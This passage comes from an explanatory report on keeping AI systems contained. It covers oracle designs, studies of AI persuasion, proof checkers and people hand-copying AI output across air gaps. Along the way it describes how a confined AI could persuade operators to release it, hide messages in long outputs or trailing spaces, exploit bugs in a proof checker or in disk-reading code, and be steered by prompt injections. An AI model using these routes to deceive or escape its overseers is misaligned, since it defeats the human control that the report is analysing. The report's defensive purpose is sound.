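Cohen and colleagues try to close the gap by making the machine favor models of the world that need little memory. Each model gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory the model needs during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a model that needs ten more units of memory than another gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight. Keeping track of the outside world as well as the room should take more memory, so the machine should come to favor models in which nothing outside matters until the episode ends. As β approaches 0, the probability that the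 machine eventually settles on such models approaches 1.

This proof has several limitations. It covers only what happens eventually, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reasons to expect good behavior before then. It also assumes that the dangerous models need more memory. Their evidence is that, among game-playing programs with above-average scores, memory use rose with the size of the game environment. Finally, the algorithm can't be run, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times over. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable" and hope its principles will carry over to practical systems.

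Even a practical version would answer only questions that the operator can judge inside the room. The machine earns reward for convincing answers, which may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues suggest that after a wrong answer, a team could use the next episode to ask the machine for the strongest argument against its next proposal, and become better judges with each round. They consider such deception safe enough to fix by trial and error. That seems right for a flawed proof but too optimistic for a flawed vaccine, which could kill people even if the machine never tried to gain power.

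The three designs handle the same questions very differently.

| Question | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle | Sealed room |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will this company earn next year? | Yes, but as if nobody had read the forecast | Only as a choice among ranges, and the answer may affect the result | Poorly, because the reward comes before the result |
| Which of these 32 sites has the most oil? | Yes, if operators drill after an erasure | Yes, if operators drill enough sites to score it | Only as far as the operator can judge from data in the room |
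| What would be a promising plan for cancer research? | No, unless a program can score plans | No, because the plan is too long | Yes, if the operator can recognize a good plan |
| Can you prove this theorem? | Yes, because a program can score the proof | Only yes or no, without the proof | Yes |

### How much a text conversation can change a reader's mind

All these designs try to remove the AI's incentive to manipulate people because their designers doubted that people could resist. For a long time there was little evidence about whether they could. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal experiments in which one person played a confined AI and tried to persuade another to let it out. The person playing the AI succeeded surprisingly often, but these were games between volunteers.

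There is now much better evidence on persuasion in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

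The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In a later experiment, 43 of them returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The researchers also recruited professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

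| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group. When participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

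These results make manipulation by an oracle more plausible, but they don't show that an oracle could persuade its operators to release it. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, and the participants were paid volunteers with little at stake. Moving someone 13 points on a policy question is also much easier than getting a trained operator to break a security rule. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. However, an oracle's operators might talk to it every day for years.

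The experiments also offer some support for limiting an oracle's output. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They think the normal version did better because it could make more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 for the restricted version. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

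But the slower AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion. Each of its replies carried about 2,600 bits, assuming six characters per word and eight bits per character. That is hundreds of times more than the five-bit answers in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example. The experiment suggests that less text means less influence, but it doesn't show how little text would be safe.

Warning readers may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research that found labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The reward-based designs address the problem more directly because they give the machine no incentive to persuade anyone of anything, except that in the sealed room it still has an incentive to convince someone that its answer is good. But nobody has shown that training a large language model with such a reward would reliably produce a system that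 pursues only that reward.

### Honest answers in the wrong hands

An oracle can also cause harm by giving a correct answer to the wrong person. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, model this as a contest between a defender and an attacker who receive the same advice from an AI. In one example, a treasure lies in one of two places, each player searches one place, and they share the treasure if both find it. With no advice, each gets half on average. If only the defender learns the location, the defender's share rises to three quarters. If both learn it, each gets half, the same as with no advice.

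Their main theorem covers a broad class of contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If the AI's public advice is always enough for the defender to find the best strategy, it is also enough for an equally capable attacker. Real disputes are rarely so strictly opposed, and the theorem concerns advice in general, not isolation. Still, it suggests that isolation can be useful even if the AI isn't scheming. The owner of an oracle in a locked building decides who may enter, and so can give its advice to defenders alone. That protection lasts only as long as the people inside keep the answers secret, and it excludes honest members of the public who could have used the same advice.

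### Why customers prefer systems that act

Even a perfectly safe oracle might find few buyers. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tool AIs, which only compute and advise while people approve and carry out every action. He expects tool AIs to be less economically valuable, because waiting for people is slow, and less intelligent, because an agent can learn from the results of its own actions and choose what to learn next.

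An online post, *Tools want to become agents*, adds that the advice itself may push users toward agents. Suppose a company asks a tool AI how best to reach a goal with the company's resources. The AI is one of those resources and may be faster and more capable than any employee, so the best plan may be to let it carry out the work.

The market has mostly developed as Gwern predicted, with ChatGPT gaining a browser and other tools within months of its release. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the shift to agents happened for the ordinary business reason that users want them.

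Some critics of Gwern's argument reply that agents and tools may specialize. Most of a language model's ability comes from learning to predict existing text, which doesn't require it to act in the world. On this view, a very large model could do most of the thinking without being an agent, while other systems act on its answers. This is a plausible way to divide the work, but it does little to preserve isolation. If the large model's answers go straight to an agent that acts on them, the pair can do whatever an agent can do. The large model stays isolated only if a person reads its answers and decides what to do, which brings back the delay Gwern described.

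An oracle could be worth building even if most customers prefer agents. A hospital that wants to book appointments will buy an agent, but a laboratory with one very valuable question, such as how to design a new antibiotic, might wait weeks for an answer from a system that it would never connect to the internet. It is unclear how many such questions there are, and a company that has spent billions of dollars training a model will usually want to sell it for other purposes too. Oracles therefore seem most realistic where the answer is valuable, the delay is tolerable and somebody can check the result.

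### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics comes closest to meeting all three conditions. A reader has to follow the argument of an ordinary proof and may miss a mistake, but every step of a formal proof follows from explicit axioms by explicit rules, so a fairly simple program can check it. The program accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so eloquence and false claims of authority have no effect.

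For similar reasons, Sarma and Hay recommended studying oracles in mathematics. They considered consumer question-answering systems poor subjects because companies built them so differently that they were hard to analyze as a group. They preferred computer algebra systems, which solve equations and calculate integrals, and described them as primitive oracles for mathematics. These systems are fast but have known design flaws. Theorem provers are more trustworthy, but writing a proof for one is often harder than doing the most rigorous mathematics on paper. Sarma and Hay wanted researchers to combine the two. They also warned that a more general AI might exploit errors in a mathematical component to mislead its users with answers that are hard to verify.

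A proof checker can greatly narrow the output channel. Suppose a sealed machine writes a formal proof 100,000 lines long. At 50 characters per line, that is 40 million bits, more than enough to hide a message. But the proof can go straight to a checker inside the same sealed room, and the operators can release only the verdict. People outside then receive a single bit, and they know the theorem is true without having to trust the machine. Longer problems divide into smaller theorems, and the checker can verify each one before the machine starts on the next. Armstrong and O'Rourke considered this kind of problem best for low-bandwidth oracles.

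Mathematicians would lose something under this arrangement, because they often value a proof's ideas more than its conclusion. Reading the proof would give them the ideas but bring back the risk of manipulation, though the checker would still guarantee that the result is correct. However, a sufficiently capable machine might find a bug that makes the checker accept a false proof, so the checker has to be small enough for people to examine thoroughly.

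Current models can do a great deal of mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with machine-checked proofs. A mathematician would need years to check that many papers, but a program can verify the formal proofs much faster. The manuscripts would support the case for a sealed oracle only if the model wrote them without network access. Claude Opus 5's perfect Olympiad score is clearer evidence, because the model had no tools.

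The same method could help with software, where engineers already use theorem provers to verify critical programs and hardware. A sealed machine could write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. The company could then use the program without trusting the machine that wrote it.

But a checker verifies only the statement it receives, which may not be what people meant. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts its customers by name, but specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A useless program that always returns an empty list would have a valid proof, because an empty list has no names out of order. The company also needed to require that the output contain the same customers as the input.

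That mistake is easy to spot, but mistakes are harder to find in the specification for an aircraft's control system, which may run to hundreds of pages and which the machine may help to write. People then have to read the specification as carefully as they would have read the proof. For many tasks, such as negotiating a fair contract or planning a good school, nobody knows how to write a complete specification, so a person still has to read the machine's answer and decide whether to believe it.

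## People copying AI output by hand: how much gets through

Someone who has to read an isolated computer's answers anyway can also be its only link to the outside. In human transcription, people type what they read on its screen into a connected computer, so no data passes between the two by cable or disk.

### Where the idea comes from

Older designs include parts of this arrangement. The human liaison in Bloom and Multicore's description of boxing and the operator in Cohen and colleagues' sealed room both read text from a confined AI, though neither has to copy out long documents. More recently, the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research center at Harvard, described a proposal by James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali for containing powerful models that might go rogue. Their design, Guillotine, is a hypervisor, software that runs virtual machines and controls what they can reach.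 It would combine an air gap, hardware-enforced limits and fail-safes like those at nuclear power plants.

One suggestion in online discussions was to keep an AI in a sandbox, have it make art and games, check these for anything dangerous, and then sell them. Critics replied that this would gain only a little time. Another objection was that a model doing useful work needs much more input and output than a chat window provides.

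Nobody appears to have published a test of people copying an AI system's output by hand. Developers have little commercial reason to try it because connected models earn more, as *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out. Any estimate of how much text could get through by hand therefore has to start from how fast people type and how much text AI agents produce.

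Carrying files on a disk would be much faster than typing them, and it is the usual practice with air-gapped computers. In *Air Gaps*, Schneier (2013) advised downloading new software on another computer and carrying it over on removable media. But a computer runs thousands of lines of code to read the file system on a USB stick or CD, and Spinellis, in *A Better Air Gap*, warned that an infected computer could write a disk that exploits a bug in that code. He was worried about attacks on the isolated computer, but a capable AI on that computer might try the same attack on computers outside. Typing the output by hand avoids this risk because no disk is carried across.

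### How fast people type and AI agents write

Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, timed 168,960 volunteers as they copied 15 English sentences each. The average speed was 51.56 words a minute. Typing researchers count every five characters as a word, so this is about 260 characters a minute. The fastest tenth averaged about 90 words a minute and the slowest tenth about 21. People who had taken a typing course were only slightly faster than those who had not, averaging 54 words a minute compared with 49.

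Someone copying a computer program all day would probably be slower than the volunteers in Dhakal and colleagues' study, who were asked to read and memorize each sentence before typing it and were timed only from the first keypress to the last. The sentences had at most 70 characters, few digits and simple punctuation, whereas programs are full of brackets and underscores. Each volunteer also typed for only about three minutes in total. But an employer could hire only fast typists, and the fastest tenth would finish a job in a little under 60% of the average time.

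A person reading 250 words a minute, a plausible speed for ordinary prose, can read a page of 2,000 characters in less than two minutes, but typing it takes almost eight. Reading a program closely enough to find a mistake takes much longer than reading prose, and the time varies with the program.

At eight bits per character, an average typist transmits about 35 bits a second, while a gigabit network cable can carry nearly 30 million times as much. But a typist can still copy about 55 pages in a seven-hour day, far more than the five-bit answers of Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle. Hand copying on its own therefore does little to stop an AI from sending out a long, persuasive document.

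AI models write far faster than anyone types. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI took under a second to write a reply that an average typist would need almost six minutes to copy. The difference grows when many copies of a model work together. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using about 64 copies of Claude at once to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, into another programming language. At their fastest, the copies together wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute. At 35 characters a line, 175 people would have to type without a break to keep up.

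### Copying out a finished program

Most of the text that agents write on a large project is drafts, reviews and corrections, which nobody has to copy. Sumner's project gives an idea of how much is left to copy.

Bun had 535,496 lines of code in the Zig language, not counting comments. Sumner wanted it in Rust because Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, catches many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. He and Claude first wrote a guide to translating Zig into Rust. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. Copies of Claude then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and hundreds of failing test files. The project took 11 days in May 2026, and Sumner merged the new version once it had passed all the tests on all six platforms.

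The table covers a hypothetical case in which the agents worked on an isolated network and people typed out the result. It is based on 35 characters a line, a typing speed of 260 characters a minute, and typists who work seven hours a day for 11 days in a row.

| What people copy | Amount | Typing time | Typists needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many lines as the original program | 535,496 lines | 1,200 hours | 16 |
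| The Rust version as of July | About 780,000 lines | 1,750 hours | 23 |
| Every line that the merge added | 1,009,272 lines | 2,260 hours | 30 |
| Everything the agents wrote | 690 million tokens | 177,000 hours | 2,300 |

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The last row assumes four characters per token. The July count is probably the best guide to the finished program's size, although it includes some later changes.

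A team of 23 typists would be manageable, but they could start only when the agents had mostly finished, so the project would take about three weeks instead of 11 days. At $25 an hour, their wages would add about $44,000 to the token cost, which Sumner puts at roughly $165,000 at standard prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the translation by hand. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he may be inclined to rate Claude's contribution highly. But the typing would take less than one person-year, or less than two at half the assumed speed. If the agents could do the same work in isolation, hand copying would preserve much of the benefit of using them.

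They probably could have done most of it in isolation, because their feedback came mainly from the compiler and the tests. The isolated network would have needed its own Linux, Mac and Windows machines. Someone would also have had to bring in the original program. Typing it would take another 1,200 hours, so a site would more likely use a disk that never leaves or a one-way link that only carries data in.

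Other kinds of output vary widely in how long they take to copy. A chemist can usually write down the structure of a promising drug molecule in under a minute, and a 2,000-word legal memo takes about 40 minutes. A formal proof of 100,000 lines, at 50 characters a line, takes about 320 hours. Images are impractical to copy by hand. A one-megabyte image becomes about 1.3 million characters when a computer converts it to letters and digits, and typing those would take 85 hours. A company that wanted to sell art or games from a sealed machine would need another way to get them out.

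### Copying every step of an agent's work

Hand copying is much less practical when an agent has to react to the outside world as it works. Suppose an isolated agent needs 500 tool calls for a task on the live internet. For each call, a person types the agent's 200-character command into a connected computer, then types the 2,000-character reply into the isolated one. A one-way link could carry the replies, leaving people to type only the commands.

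| | People type commands and replies | Replies return over a one-way link |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | 1,100,000 | 100,000 |
| Typing time per call | 8.5 minutes | 46 seconds |
| Typing time for the task | 70 hours | 6.4 hours |

Five hundred calls is a lot, but plausible. The OSWorld 2.0 computer-use test allows up to 500 actions per task. METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

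More typists could copy a finished program faster by each taking a different part. They would help an agent much less, because it often can't choose its second command until it has read the reply to the first. Several people could split up a long reply, but someone would then have to put the pieces back in order.

The one-way link saves so much time because replies are usually longer than commands. Ordinary web traffic goes in both directions, with each computer confirming what it has received, so a connected computer outside the air gap has to run the command, collect the complete reply and send it through the link. That computer gets no confirmation that the reply arrived intact, so it may have to send spare copies or extra data for repairing errors. If a reply still goes missing, the agent has to ask a person to request it again.

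This kind of link also lets in hostile text, including prompt injections. An agent that followed an injected instruction couldn't automatically send stolen data out, because a typist still has to enter every command. The protection depends on the typist noticing when a command contains something it shouldn't.

Even with the link, the isolated agent would be slow. A connected agent whose calls took two seconds each would finish all 500 in about 17 minutes, while the isolated one would need most of a working day. Prices could change in that time, and a website might log the agent out while it waited for someone to type.

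Designers can reduce how often information has to cross the air gap. An agent that needs 50 documents can request them all in one command, and an agent that needs to search widely could use a stored copy of the web on the isolated network. Putting the right tools on that network can help even more. If Sumner's compiler had been outside the air gap, people would have had to type in about 16,000 error messages. At 200 characters each, typing them all once would take about 205 hours, and there would usually be more to type because fixing some errors reveals others.

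Copying output by hand suits work that an isolated system can finish alone and deliver at the end. It can't replace a connection for work that needs frequent replies from outside, such as negotiating with a supplier or repairing a live website.

### Reviewing instead of copying

Instead of having people copy AI output by hand, an organization could have them review it and then send it over a cable. People read faster than they type, so the same staff could let more through. But overloaded reviewers can approve output they have barely read, whereas output waits if typists can't keep up.

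He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it into the main version. The researchers analyzed records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

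The developers had started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues could compare each developer's monthly output before and after starting, then subtract the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. The analysis covered the 564 developers active for at least three months, including 113 who never adopted the tools. Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but the main estimate of AI's own contribution was a smaller increase of about 46%. The exact size of that contribution is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools.

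The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
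| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. There were too many changes for people to examine them all closely. Reviewers had not lost interest in AI-written changes in particular, which received about 9% more human comments than similar changes by the same developer and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

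He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, which is a little generous, since the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. Even a steady merge rate would be weak evidence of quality, because reviews have become less thorough. Reverts, in which developers undo a change after merging it, are better evidence, and their share of all pull requests fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature over the next week or two.

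These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they could easily miss a gradual decline. They don't count outages or undiscovered bugs, and they don't measure how hard the program has become to maintain. The company may also have used AI mainly for safer changes. An organization worried about the AI itself has a further problem, because nobody will revert a deliberately hidden flaw until someone discovers it.

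Other evidence on review is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers software projects from 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among contributors the researchers call fleet operators, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, and it later fell below 30%.

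*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI close without an explicit review. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) weights projects equally, so that the largest don't dominate, and finds that the typical project merged almost nothing without review. Among projects that did skip reviews, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Teams may be saving their attention for riskier changes. AI use doesn't always weaken review, but the company that He and colleagues studied reached its target while its people examined a smaller share of the code.

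Typing might have been practical there. The median pull request in April 2026 changed 61 lines, which would take about eight minutes to copy. Each developer's 44 monthly requests would take about six hours to type if all were that size, though a few very large changes could raise the total a lot. Nobody could skip this step, because code would reach the other computer only if someone typed it. But a typist can copy a line without understanding it, so the company would still need reviewers.

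The company dealt with its backlog mainly by having software do the reviews. An isolated site can't speed up its typists this way, because software that copied the text would amount to a data link.

### Staffing thousands of agents

AI developers face the same shortage of human attention. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the company's software.

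Suppose a company ran 30,000 agents at once on isolated computers. If they produced finished code at the same average rate per agent as the 64 agents on the Bun project, about 3,100 people would have to be typing at any moment to copy it. If each agent instead needed someone to type a 200-character command every minute, and replies returned over a one-way link, about 23,000 people would have to be typing. If people also had to type 2,000-character replies, that would rise to about 254,000. Covering the whole day in seven-hour shifts would take more than three times as many employees, or about 10,700 in the first case.

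The first case also assumes that the agents combine their work before anyone copies it. On the Bun project, 64 agents produced a single program about 1% as long as everything they wrote. Thirty thousand agents answering questions from different customers would have no shared product, so people would have to copy every answer.

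## People copying AI output by hand: errors and what copying protects against

Thousands of typists would also make a lot of mistakes. A misspelled word in a memo rarely matters, but one wrong character can stop a program from running or change what it does.

### How often people make copying mistakes

The volunteers in Dhakal and colleagues' typing study left an average of 1.17% of characters wrong, even after making about 2.3 corrections per sentence. At that rate, a 2,000-character page would contain about 23 errors. Fast typists were more accurate. The fastest tenth left 0.71% of characters wrong and the slowest tenth 1.78%. People who had taken a typing course had a slightly lower error rate (1.02%) than those who had not (1.23%).

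These figures probably overstate the problem for paid staff, because the volunteers were typing from memory and nothing depended on their accuracy. Clinical research gives a better idea of how accurately trained staff copy, because clerks there have entered patients' data from paper forms into computers for decades. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, combined results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. They counted errors per field, where a field is one item such as a date or a blood pressure reading.

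| How the data got into the computer | Fields with an error |
|---|---|
| Someone typed it once | 0.29% |
| Double entry (typing it twice and comparing) | 0.14% |
| A machine scanned the form | 0.74% |
| Staff picked it out of medical records | 6.57% |

If a field has three characters on average, an error rate of 0.29% per field is about 0.1% per character. But across studies, error rates for data typed once ranged from 0.04% to 6.5% of fields, so an organization would have to measure its own typists' error rate.

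Staff made the most errors with medical records, probably because they had to find and interpret the information as well as type it. This suggests that people who carry an AI's output across an air gap should copy it word for word. Summarizing it would take less typing but give them more chances to make mistakes.

### From an error rate to a spoiled file

Suppose a typist gets each character wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of copying *n* characters without a mistake is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1%, a 70-character line has a 93% chance of being perfect. A file of 50 such lines, or 3,500 characters, has only a 3% chance and would contain 3.5 errors on average.

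The last column of the table applies the same error rates to the Rust version of Bun, at about 780,000 lines of 35 characters.

| Characters wrong | Chance of a perfect 70-character line | Chance of a perfect 3,500-character file | Errors in Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.17% | 44% | Practically zero | About 320,000 |
| 0.1% | 93% | 3% | 27,300 |
| 0.01% | 99.3% | 70% | 2,730 |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 97% | 273 |

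The typists would have an even chance of copying the whole program perfectly only if they averaged no more than one mistake per about 39 million characters. Training could not make them that accurate, so a site that copies programs by hand needs a way to find and correct errors.

The formula underestimates how many files would be perfect, because real mistakes come in clusters. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* describes a health study in which staff entered data from four sites. At one site they entered about 690 items for each of 1,533 people, and 2.12% of the items were wrong at first. 56% of the records had no errors and the others averaged 33 each, whereas if the errors had been independent, practically every record would have contained at least one. One possible cause is a clerk who skips a line and then types the rest of the page into the wrong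 boxes. Clustering leaves more files intact but doesn't reduce the total number of errors that someone has to find.

### Why programs and numbers suffer more than prose

Prose contains more information than a reader needs, so a reader who sees "the pateint recovered" knows what the writer meant. Numbers lack this redundancy. If a typist turns a dose of 15 milligrams into 51, a reader can't see the mistake without already knowing what the dose should be.

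Large data sets can tolerate some mistakes. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* covers four clinical trials of a drug against intestinal worms. Typing the data twice reduced errors but had little effect on the trials' conclusions about how well the drug worked, because a few wrong entries don't change an average much. With code, however, a single wrong line can stop the whole program from working.

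A compiler catches many typing errors, such as a misspelled name that appears nowhere else in the program. It usually can't catch a mistake that leaves the program valid. If a typist changes "less than" to "less than or equal to", or an interest rate of 0.05 to 0.5, the program will run and give wrong answers.

Some copying mistakes can also do damage when the program is run. Ornstein (1982), in *Perceptions*, recalls spending four and a half hours typing in a program that checked his computer system. He worried that a typing error could be fatal, because the program had access to every part of the system. He compared his copy with the printed listing once, but when he ran the program, it overwrote the system disk.

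### Typing everything twice

Ornstein's method of comparing a copy with the original by eye doesn't work well. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to enter data in one of three ways. One group typed everything once, another typed it once and then checked it by eye, and the third used double entry, in which the computer compared two typed versions and marked the differences. After training, each student entered 30 data sheets.

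The students who checked by eye made about 31 times as many errors as those who used double entry, and did not do significantly better than those who never checked. In an early report on the experiment, students averaged about 12 errors with single entry, 11 with checking by eye and 0.4 with double entry, out of 1,260 entries each. Double entry took about 60% longer than typing everything once.

Hensley, Grob and Barchard (2011), in *Double entry and read aloud identify more errors than visual checking*, tested reading entries aloud as another way to check them. Double entry and reading aloud both removed significantly more errors than checking by eye, which left 14 times as many in the data.

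In Garza and colleagues' figures, double entry only halved the error rate. Those figures compare studies with different staff and ways of counting errors, so the randomized experiments are better evidence of the method's effect. But the students had never entered data before, and experienced clerks have fewer errors to remove. According to the report on the worm-drug trials, double entry is better than the alternatives whatever the clerk's skill, and whether one person types everything twice or two people type it once each.

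For an air gap, two people would probably be better, because one person might misread the same character the same way both times. If each typist gets 0.1% of characters wrong independently, both will be wrong at the same place about once in a million characters. In Bun that would happen about 27 times, and the comparison would miss only the cases where both typists made the same mistake. But the copying would take roughly 3,500 hours instead of 1,750. *README OCR*, a note on recovering old programs from paper, describes people who tried this with source code and found it "hellish and time-consuming".

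### How magazine readers checked their typing

In the 1980s, home computer magazines printed whole programs for readers to type in. COMPUTE! told readers in its typing guide that they had to copy every punctuation mark exactly. Brannon (1984) warned in *The Automatic Proofreader* that a trivial error could freeze the computer. The reader then usually had to switch it off and on again, which erased everything they had typed.

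Brannon's solution was a small program that computed a checksum, a short code calculated from the characters in a line. The magazine printed the correct checksum for every line of a listing. After the reader typed each line, the computer displayed the checksum for what they had typed, and if the two differed, the reader knew which line to fix. This takes much less work than typing everything twice.

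A checksum detects only mistakes that change it. Antic (1986), a magazine for Atari users, published a version that added up the numerical codes of the characters in a line, and admitted that it did not detect swapped characters. For example, the codes for the digits 1 and 2 are 49 and 50, so both "12" and "21" add up to 99. Multiplying each code by its position solves this, because "12" then gives 49 × 1 + 50 × 2 = 149, while "21" gives 50 × 1 + 49 × 2 = 148. In *The New Automatic Proofreader For Commodore*, Nelson introduced an improved checksum that he said would catch almost any typing mistake.

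Readers could also make mistakes when comparing the codes. Antic warned that someone who accepted CN instead of CM on one line would have a program that didn't run, even though they believed they had checked all of it.

At an air gap, the typist could avoid this by typing the checksum too, so that the connected computer does the comparison. A four-character checksum made of digits and the letters A to F has 65,536 possible values, so if it is well designed, roughly one mistyped line in 65,000 would go undetected. Adding four characters to a 35-character line increases the typing by about 11%, so copying Bun would take about 1,950 hours plus the time to retype bad lines. The AI couldn't use the checksums to send extra information, because the text of each line completely determines its checksum.

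### How volunteers copied PGP from books

The largest known case of people using paper to move a program past a barrier involved Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), Phil Zimmermann's encryption program. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software as a munition, but The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* explains that it did not ban the export of books containing source code. PGP's developers therefore published the program as a book, and people abroad scanned it.

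Hortmann (1995), in *new source of PGP sourcecode*, reported a fairly small early attempt in which his students at the University of Bremen scanned a book of an earlier version of PGP's source code. He expected semi-automatic editing to fix most of the mistakes and the compiler to detect the rest.

PGP version 5.0, in 1997, filled 12 volumes and more than 6,000 pages. According to Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008), more than 70 people across Europe worked on it for over 1,000 hours. Green (1997) told volunteers in a mailing-list message to expect 100 pages each, with an error-correcting code for every page. About 20 people finished the last and worst pages in teams of two and three over two days at a Dutch open-air festival.

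Antonomasia (1997), one of the proofreaders, explained in *Text Formatting in Literary Works* why the proofreading took so long. The scanning software seemed to be designed for ordinary language, so it changed "*bn" in the code to "*ten". A tab could hide up to eight spaces after it, and nobody could count them on paper. The software also sometimes misread the checksums, so a line could fail its check even when the code was correct. Comments, which are notes for programmers that the computer ignores, took up perhaps 30% of the work.

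Scanning may not have saved any work. At 2,000 characters per page, an average typist could have typed all 6,000 pages in about 770 hours, though the typed text would also have needed correcting. *README OCR* says that correcting scanned source code is usually as much work as retyping it.

For version 5.5, a few months later, two people corrected about 5,000 pages in roughly 100 hours. *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading* (Camphausen, 1998) includes an explanation of their speed from one of them, Teun Nijssen. The new books showed tabs and extra spaces as visible marks, a document feeder handled the pages, and a new program helped to repair errors. Correcting 100 pages took between half an hour and four hours. For a compressed file that filled 217 pages, they deleted the pages with errors and scanned them again, which left 30 bad pages and then 6 to correct by hand.

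Better preparation had raised the speed from about 6 pages an hour to 50, but it also meant that people read much less of the code. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 2 hours and 40 minutes for 100 pages, so nobody could have read them all in half an hour. People can't make sense of a compressed file anyway. This didn't matter much for PGP, because the volunteers wanted an exact copy of a program that anyone could inspect. An AI developer that scanned printouts from an isolated machine would get most of the speed of a data link, but would lose the protection of having a person read the output.

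The checksums showed only that a copy matched the original, not that the code was safe. If someone had hidden a flaw in PGP that let them read other people's messages, the volunteers would have copied the flaw too, and the checksums would still have matched.

### What typing filters out

A person who retypes only the visible text of a file does not copy anything hidden in it. A word-processor document may include deleted paragraphs, the names of earlier authors and small programs called macros. An image can carry a message in color changes too slight for anyone to notice.

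Plain text can also hide data. An AI could end some lines of a program with a space and others without one. The difference is invisible and usually doesn't affect how the program runs, but each line would carry one bit. The 780,000 lines of Bun could carry about 49 pages of hidden text this way. Someone retyping the program would leave out the spaces without knowing they were there.

If a checksum counts spaces at the ends of lines, as it did in the PGP books, the typist will get an error until the copy includes them. Antonomasia suggested checksums that ignore spacing, or a rule that no line may end with a space, to make proofreading easier. At an air gap, the same rules would also stop an AI from using those spaces to send secret messages.

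Typing also prevents anything from running automatically. Opening a file from an isolated machine might start a macro, but typed text does nothing until someone runs it, so the organization has time to inspect a program first. This offers little protection if people habitually run whatever they have just typed.

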